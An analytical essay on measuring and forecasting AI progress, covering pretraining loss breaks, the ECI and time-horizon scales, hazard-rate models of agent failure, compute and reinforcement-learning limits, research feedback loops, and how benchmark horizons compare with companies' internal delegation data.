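Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks because it needs no pass mark or human baseline. An evaluator takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gives to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

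AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these figures. In this fit, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR's range for the speedup is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

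Assuming natural logarithms, these rates mean that perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. At the fitted rates, loss fell by more in the nine months after the break (0.12) than in the four years before it (0.09). The change is far too large to dismiss as the kind of noise that affects time horizons, but it is harder to say what caused it and whether it will last.

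gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that most of it was already public knowledge. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is right where METR's line bends. GPT-6.2 Astra followed some five or six months later by gw's reckoning. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time to fix the remaining problems and train at a larger scale with chips that had been waiting for a working recipe. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

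If gw is right, the flat and steep periods should be considered together. Over the whole period, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the rate before the break and less than a third of the rate since. The steep fall should also end once OpenAI has used up its two years of postponed improvements. Another year or two at 0.156 would be hard to explain as a backlog.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, offers a partial check. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as one would expect if OpenAI had a pretraining problem that Anthropic did not. But the possible acceleration at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's backlog does not fully explain the faster decline in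 2026. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the values are not directly comparable.

### Why loss broke its trend and the composite scores did not

A much faster fall in loss should make models better at almost everything, so a break of this size should show up in benchmark results. But the ECI and the MCI stayed on their earlier trends in early 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

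Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while benchmark results also depend on how well it uses many tokens in a row. A reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens trying an approach, noticing an error and starting again. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Techkoll reports that Kaplan saw this at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. The METR researchers think the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both composite indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect the two abilities combined.

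Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ECI rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points might come from better pretraining and 13 from better use of tokens. In 2026, the split might be 10 and 5. The trend in training loss would then break sharply, even though the ECI kept rising at the same rate.

The hypothesis is weakest on timing, because the contribution from reasoning would have to shrink just as the contribution from pretraining grew, and by a similar amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but the hypothesis doesn't require this and there is no public evidence for it. A lower loss on OpenAI's own code may also help less on other tasks, or the change may show up in the benchmarks later. The METR researchers call their account one possible explanation, which is fair for now.

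A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's training loss would have seen very slow progress in 2024 and 2025, even though reasoning models sped it up in those years. The forecaster would then have concluded that progress accelerated sevenfold in 2026, when composite scores showed no acceleration.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on a scale are equal amounts of progress. Gregory Lewis, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that this assumption isn't justified for any measure of AI capability. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as one from 30 to 40 because physics gives temperature a scale with equal steps. There is no comparable theory for the ECI, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain as one from 140 to 150. A higher score shows that a model is probably better, but not by how much.

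The logistic function in the ECI's basic equation determines the spacing between scores. With a slope of 1, a model gains one unit by going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark, or from 88% to 95%. Epoch AI assumes, rather than finds, that these steps are equal. Lewis thinks another reasonable function would change the details but not the broad picture. The benchmarks are a bigger concern, because their makers design each new test to separate the models they expect in the next year or two. A steady line may therefore partly reflect how test makers keep pace with models, and the acceleration that both the ECI and the time horizon showed in 2024 may partly come from measurement practices they share.

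Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but equal increases in hours are not necessarily equal gains in capability. If they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would exceed all earlier progress in AI, which few people believe. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is a little over one doubling, about as much as going from two minutes to five. Progress is therefore exponential when measured in hours, but the same models improve linearly when measured in ECI points, and neither description is more correct.

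The claim that some future AI will be thousands of times more capable than GPT-4 is meaningful if it refers to time horizons. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a horizon 4,000 times as long would be 267 hours, or a little over a month and a half of full-time work. A horizon of one working week is already 600 times GPT-4's. These multiples overstate progress, however, because the increase from 4 to 30 minutes accounts for a factor of 7.5, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises over that range. The claim is meaningless on the ECI, because a scale with an arbitrary zero has no ratios. On a test where GPT-4 scored 5%, no system can score more than 20 times as high.

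Even on a single test, the size of an improvement depends on how it is measured. A model that goes from 27% to 88% has 3.3 times the score, makes a sixth as many errors, and has 20 times the odds of answering correctly. An author who writes "thousands of times more capable" without naming the quantity tells the reader only that the system will be much better.

Lewis's objection has less force against sudden breaks. If y is a smooth rescaling of a measure x, so that y = g(x), then the slope of y over time is g′(x) times the slope of x. Immediately before and after a break, x has the same value, so g′(x) is also the same and cancels in the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. A sudden doubling of pace is therefore a doubling on every smooth scale, at least close to the break. Further away, g′(x) may not cancel. METR's factor of 1.9 compares whole years, so it does depend on AECI points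 near the top of the scale being roughly equivalent to those lower down.

If the ECI were merely OpenAI's loss on a different scale, a sevenfold break in one would have to appear in the other, because changing the scale cannot remove such a break. The two must therefore measure partly different things, as METR's researchers suppose.

The best reply to Lewis is to tie the scale to something people already count. Nguyen and Fithian see this as the key idea behind the time-horizon chart, which expresses an abstract ability in units of human time. They cite as a precedent the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading. The ECI gives up such an anchor in exchange for combining many more benchmarks. When the scale is in human time, "twice as long" is a fact about the tasks, whatever one believes about capability. Ratios can also be taken literally for outcomes such as money earned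 or hours of labour saved.

This answers only part of the objection, because tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. But many forecasts don't need each doubling of task length to be an equal advance in capability. To predict when an agent will complete tasks that take a person a month, a forecaster needs the trend in task length to continue to a month, and the tasks at that length to resemble the work in question.

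## Theory: why growth might be exponential and what would bend it

Forecasters can extend a trend more safely when they know its cause. If horizons grow because companies buy more computing power, for example, forecasters can watch that spending and expect growth in horizons to slow when spending growth does. The main explanation starts from how small errors add up over a long task. It explains the exponential shape well but the pace less well.

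### Errors that add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the horizon in steps:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.5% has a horizon of 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and pointed out that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be slowing.

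Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, add two regularities that turn this into growth over time. Error tends to fall as a power of training compute C, and compute has grown exponentially with some doubling time D:

ε = b · C^(−a)  and  C = C₀ · 2^(t/D)

Substituting both into the formula for n gives:

n = [ln(1/q) · C₀^a / b] · 2^(at/D)

The horizon therefore doubles every D/a months. If the time a person needs for a task is proportional to its number of steps, the horizon in hours doubles at the same rate. The success rate q affects only the constant factor, so the 50% and 80% horizons should have the same doubling time, and METR found that they nearly do.

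Growth in training compute can explain why the trend is exponential, but something else must explain most of its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much compute, which puts the exponent a at about 0.15. With compute doubling every 5.3 months, the horizon would then double only every 34 months, while METR's long-run figure is between six and seven months.

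The same derivation can also produce an S-curve. Some errors may not respond to compute, for instance because a task's instructions are ambiguous. If these set a floor of ε₀ on the error rate per step, the horizon becomes ln(1/q) / (ε₀ + b · C^(−a)). With compute growing exponentially, this is exactly the logistic curve, with a ceiling of ln(1/q)/ε₀. A floor of one error in a thousand steps would cap the 50% horizon at 693 steps.

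Sinha and colleagues' formula assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction, but only to illustrate the idea. In their experiments, the error rate rose as the task went on. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, its later answers became even less accurate.

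Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Changing how models use their tokens can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon without the steady fall in error that the derivation assumes.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, offers a way to test the idea without counting steps. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute for something that hasn't failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

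S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried the same form on a set of maths puzzles and found that real models come close to it, even though such puzzles often depend on one good idea rather than a long chain of steps.

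If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25. METR's first figures for GPT-5 were an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

One model can't refute the constant-hazard prediction. *tdko's shortform* gives a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon, which includes the predicted 44 minutes. But when the prediction misses, the measured 80% horizon is nearly always shorter than predicted. A revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times.

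Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely. The shape κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), rises (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1) as a task goes on. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a κ of 0.67. Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on the finding that every model's κ was significantly below 1 rather than on the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit somewhat better.

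For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions have quite different implications:

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

An agent with a falling hazard is worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. But we can't tell from Hamilton's data which curve is right, since the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The data therefore offer almost no guidance to anyone who needs 99% reliability.

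The doubling time is much less sensitive to the choice. In Hamilton's fits, newer models have a larger λ but show no clear trend in κ. If κ stays the same, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor.

### A mix of easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard suggests that agents recover from errors or fail less often once they are past the early part of a task, but it can also appear when the hazard on each task is constant and some tasks are harder than others. For example, a hypothetical model might have a half-life of 20 hours on the easier half of tasks and 30 minutes on the harder half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would be 1 hour 58 minutes and its 80% horizon 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. On short tasks, most of its failures come from the harder half. On longer tasks, it already fails nearly all of the harder half, so its success rate falls slowly as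 length increases further.

Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it holds generally. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mix of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly, and so does a suitable mix of tasks on which the hazard rises. The Weibull fits therefore can't show that hazards fall within a task. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may add to the impression that they do, because failures per minute seem to drop there.

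Repeated runs give some of the missing information, because two runs at the same task will usually agree if success depends mainly on which task the agent gets. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks. For the five models with the longest horizons on TH1, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence for a rise was weaker on TH1.1, and for the leading models it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed.

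These estimates assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic with the open model Qwen3-8B. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. In a later experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the short-task level.

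*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in business use, also found that the hazard rises as a task continues, and advises planning for shorter tasks than a constant error rate would allow. The evidence now leans against the idea that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. But Zhao's arithmetic tasks are very different from software projects, and nobody has run the same experiment on METR's tasks.

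### Limits on compute, money and data

If compute drives the trend, slower growth in compute should slow it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve as researchers spend compute on experiments. After a short adjustment, the growth rates obey:

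growth of horizon = s · (growth of training compute + k · growth of experimental compute)

Here s is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute, and k measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If the model also includes human researchers, the reduction is 45% instead of 50%.

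The researchers estimated s at about 0.45 using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. At that value, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the training compute. This is far less than the 90-fold increase in the simple derivation, but growth in compute still doesn't fully account for METR's trend. To match it, algorithms must also have improved about 3.5-fold a year. An earlier study of algorithmic progress reached a similar figure by other means, which gives the estimate some support, but the new estimate's 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. Most of the horizons were also converted from scores on other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

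Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month 50% horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month 80% horizon would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. If the gains from compute also diminish, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

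By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, years ahead of either version. The link to compute may still hold, since the projected slowdown hasn't begun. But horizons have grown faster since 2024, although the growth of training compute has not sped up to match, so a rule that ties the two growth rates together can't explain the recent pace by itself.

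The most obvious limit is money. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion in 2026 kept tripling every year, it would pass $1.3 trillion in 2029. Fogelson and colleagues note that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. Revenue has grown fast enough so far. Electricity shortages and long data-centre construction times would also bend the curve by slowing the growth of compute.

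Training data could run short first. *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* treats a long task as a random draw of many subtasks, some of which the agent hasn't learned. The hazard, or chance of failure at each subtask, is the share it hasn't learned, and this shrinks as a power of the amount of relevant training data. In software and maths, developers can generate practice problems in bulk because a program can mark the answers. Such problems are scarcer in other fields. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is slow to confirm. On this theory, each field has its own curve, and the software curve is a poor guide to medicine or robotics.

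### Rising cost per task

Even if horizons keep growing, long tasks may be too expensive to automate near the edge of an agent's ability. *Agent economics* combines Ord's half-life with the price of running a model. If an attempt costs c per hour of human work and somebody retries until the agent succeeds, the expected cost of one success is:

cost = c · t · 2^(t/h)

A person's cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, t. Suppose, with invented prices, that an agent costs $1 for each hour of human work it attempts, a person costs $100 an hour, and the agent's half-life is two hours. The agent is then cheaper for tasks of up to 13 hours. Cutting its price tenfold raises that limit to 20 hours, but doubling its half-life raises it to 27, so cheaper computing is a weak substitute for reliability.

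The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a success at no cost, which is often untrue outside software. It also assumes a constant hazard. With a κ of 0.6, retrying would be worthwhile for tasks of up to about 47 hours at the original price. That figure is too optimistic if the low κ comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks, because retrying a hard task mostly produces more failures.

### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

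Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for the missing cause of faster progress since 2024. When companies began using it to train reasoning models, it took a small part of their training compute, so they could scale it up very quickly. If it takes 1% of the compute for a training run, a 50-fold increase raises the total by only about half, but another 50-fold increase would raise the total 17-fold. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

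One forecast from early 2026, which built on METR's January revision, predicted that progress would start to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would stay about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a lead of two years. But a forecast that extended the fast trend past the slowdown would overestimate horizons by a growing factor. *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* also predicts slower growth soon. It estimates that compute for such training is growing perhaps tenfold a year, and that this rate will fall to about fourfold as soon as 2026 and eventually to 1.5-fold, the rate of hardware progress.

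The later data show no slowdown so far. The doubling time after the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues was still about 3.6 months. As a rough check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the frontier to 17 or 18 hours a year later, but it reached about 40, which is 2.3 times as long. Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks might be just large enough to explain that gap, so the prediction for 2026 looks wrong but isn't clearly refuted. The prediction for 2027 is still open.

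The gains from reinforcement learning may also have faded without slowing the trend, if the better pretraining that lowered OpenAI's loss made up the difference. The smooth exponential would then be a series of one-off gains that happened to follow closely on one another, and forecasters who expect it to continue would be assuming that the next gain will arrive in time.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

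Feedback could bend the curve upwards. In the standard economic model of research, the growth rate g of a technology depends on the research effort R and on how far the technology A has already come:

g = c · R / A^d

The exponent d stands for diminishing returns: the larger it is, the more effort each further improvement takes. If AI does the research, R itself grows with the technology, say as A^f. Then:

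g = c · A^(f − d)

Without diminishing returns, d is zero and any feedback at all makes growth accelerate. With them, the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If f exceeds d, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. If f is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing the research. Suppose that the first doubling takes seven months and that each later one takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more:

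| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 46 months | 61 months |
| Equal | 70 months | 140 months |
| 10% longer | 112 months | 401 months |

In the top row, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. Real growth would hit some physical limit first. The three curves differ little over the first two or three doublings, so the superexponential forecast models depend heavily on their makers' assumptions.

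Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to measure whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns when compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for feedback to outweigh diminishing returns. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the fixed compute has to cover more of them.

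Growth explodes if the returns on capability and efficiency, which play the role of f/d, are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Growth exploded in 49% of the simulations. It never exploded in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The capability estimate uses METR's time-horizon trend as an input, so it isn't independent evidence for that trend.

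Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which rules out this kind of explosion. Even a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Tadepalli's model omits that bottleneck. They therefore disagree mostly about how much research people or AIs can do without large experiments, which neither paper measures.

Feedback has probably begun, since METR measured a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but AI doesn't yet run the whole loop. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

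### When an agent can correct itself

Horizons could also grow without limit while the rate of mistakes stays the same. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. Only the rest ruin the task, so the horizon becomes:

n ≈ ln(1/q) / [ε(1 − r)]

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, its 50% horizon is 69 steps without repairs, about 690 if it repairs 90% of its errors, and about 6,900 if it repairs 99%. As r, the share of errors repaired, approaches 1, the horizon goes to infinity.

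An agent can have an infinite 50% horizon without perfect repair. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing in the first hour of a task, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on, halving every hour. Its chance of finishing never drops below 65%, however long the task, so its 50% horizon is infinite, but its 80% horizon is only one hour. A forecast that a horizon will soon become unbounded can therefore be correct at one success rate and badly misleading at another.

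For an agent to keep some chance of success on arbitrarily long tasks, its hazard rate has to fall fast enough that the total risk stays finite. On a Weibull curve with the shape value of 0.37 that Hamilton found for people, the hazard falls, but too slowly to stop the chance of success from going to zero. A fast enough fall is most plausible where an agent can check its work as it goes, for example by running a program's tests, and return to the last state that passed. Zhao's restarted arithmetic chains show that a correct midpoint helps, but Zhao supplied the midpoint. An agent on a long research project would have to know for itself which of its intermediate results were right.

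Some evidence suggests that self-correction has improved. For example, o1 repeated failed actions less than GPT-4 did. Hamilton's fits, however, show no corresponding trend in κ from older to newer models. But κ also reflects the mix of tasks, so it could stay flat even if agents got better at correcting their mistakes. Recording where in a run each agent goes wrong, and how often it recovers, would test self-correction more directly.

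## Observation of real work: does the benchmark trend carry over

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks assigned by company staff. Nobody designed these tasks as tests, so forecasters can use them to check whether the benchmark trend carries over to ordinary work.

Real work may have a lower level but the same slope, meaning that agents are worse at it by a constant factor g but improve just as fast. The horizon for real work then reaches any given length after a fixed delay:

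delay = D · log₂ g

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 means a delay of 18 months. Alternatively, the horizon may double more slowly, so that the delay keeps growing. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would reach 40-hour tasks in a little over two years if its horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but would need more than eleven years if it doubled every 19 months.

### Why benchmark tasks may flatter AI

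Researchers building a benchmark need tasks that an agent can start from written instructions and that a program can score. Naam argues that this selects for cut-and-dried problems, even within computer science. An employee's task may depend on last week's meeting, unwritten conventions, or what a colleague will accept, and the employee often has to decide what counts as finished.

AI companies can also train directly on work with checkable answers. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at such work than its predecessor, relying mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Competitors in this kind of speedrun are scored on how quickly they train a small language model to a set quality, and few research decisions can be scored so clearly.

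Benchmarks can also underrate agents, because an agent being tested usually can't ask what the instructions mean, while an agent at work has a user who can explain them.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. This is consistent with a trend for messier work that has the same slope at a lower level, at least within their fairly tidy task suite.

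### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
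| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over differences this large.

These measurements are much less controlled than a benchmark's. For an earlier post in the series, published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention, so agents succeed much more often with steering than without it.

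A researcher may intervene to change the goal or add something that the first request left out, even when the agent hasn't fallen short. Benchmark instructions don't change during the task, so part of the difference between benchmarks and real work may come from how people give instructions.

OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and it would understate the improvement if they became more ambitious. In its September post, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but this doesn't show whether tasks of a given length became harder.

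Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's comparison implies that the 80% horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In the November article on AI charts, Naam argues that forecasters extrapolated benchmarks because they had no data on real work, and should update now that such data exist. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits Naam with foreseeing the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them, so Naam does not object to trend lines in general.

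The article compares the two companies' internal 80% horizons with three estimates based on benchmarks or forecasts:

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's figure | Ratio to Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

To convert ECI scores into horizons, an analyst takes the models that have both measurements and fits a straight line to the logarithm of horizon against ECI score. The line then gives an estimated horizon for a model that has only a score. If the index rises by about 15 points a year while horizons double every four months, about five points correspond to one doubling.

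Naam discusses the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a version of this objection, comparing the ECI with IQ, another scale whose points need not be equally spaced. The conversion is also least certain for the newest models, because METR had few reliable horizons for them.

But the objection can't easily explain a 33-fold gap. At five points per doubling, the scores would have to be about 25 points too high, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's longer tasks allow a rough check without the ECI. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, so its 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. The 133-fold ratio looks less secure because it assumes a frontier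 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, about three times this estimate.

How the companies and METR estimate human time could matter more. METR times people who are new to a problem, and in its test on five issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, adjusting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Much of the gap could therefore come from the human time estimates rather than the agents, though the test is too small to show how much.

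A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

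The Anthropic figure could help explain the larger frontier ratios, since the best model on the ECI may belong to a company other than OpenAI. It isn't relevant to the 33-fold ratio, which compares how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks and at work, and it doesn't give a time horizon. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders can't check whether Claude's results on real work are closer to its benchmark results.

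### Impossible tasks and the apparent slope

The third objection is that some of the tasks people assign are impossible for any agent. A file may be missing, a request may contradict itself, or an experiment may need hardware that isn't available. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, but in real work they remain and limit the success rate. If 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%.

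A ceiling on success matters most for Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations imply. Such a ceiling could keep an 80% horizon nearly flat even while agents improved rapidly on the tasks they could do.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two ranges shows how large the effect could be. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, since each is the geometric middle of its range, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

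| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon on possible tasks, if a fifth are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 80% horizon in the middle row supports Naam. It is close to Naam's estimate for OpenAI and hardly grew in seven months. But if a fifth of tasks were impossible in both months, the horizon on the rest would have doubled every six months. No published figure gives the share of impossible tasks, so a fifth is only an illustration. Excluding that fifth would also raise the October horizon less than threefold, so impossible tasks explain the apparently slow growth better than they explain the 33-fold gap in level.

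The 80% figures in this calculation also lie far outside the data. Tasks of 2.8 hours are more than three doublings longer than a 16-minute task, and small changes in the two success rates would alter the curve's steepness. Using the same steepness for both months, which METR found worked best for its own noisy data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months at every success rate.

A comparison within the observed range avoids the problem. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the log-odds of success rose steadily, agents took about four months to reach 23% on the longer tasks. This doubling time for task length at a constant success rate is close to the 3.6 months on METR's latest suite.

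For research tasks that staff choose to delegate, the data therefore suggest that horizons are shorter than on benchmarks but grow at roughly the same rate. Changes in delegation could have made that growth look faster than it was. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task a company can delegate with 80% confidence, but the evidence that the gap is widening is weak.

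### Trials with developers and maintainers

A company's success rate doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. METR studied this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

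The longest time horizon measured at the time was about an hour, so an agent could succeed on many benchmark tasks without helping people who knew their code well. The study used models from early 2025, so its result is now historical. It also measured people working with AI, whereas a time horizon measures an agent working alone.

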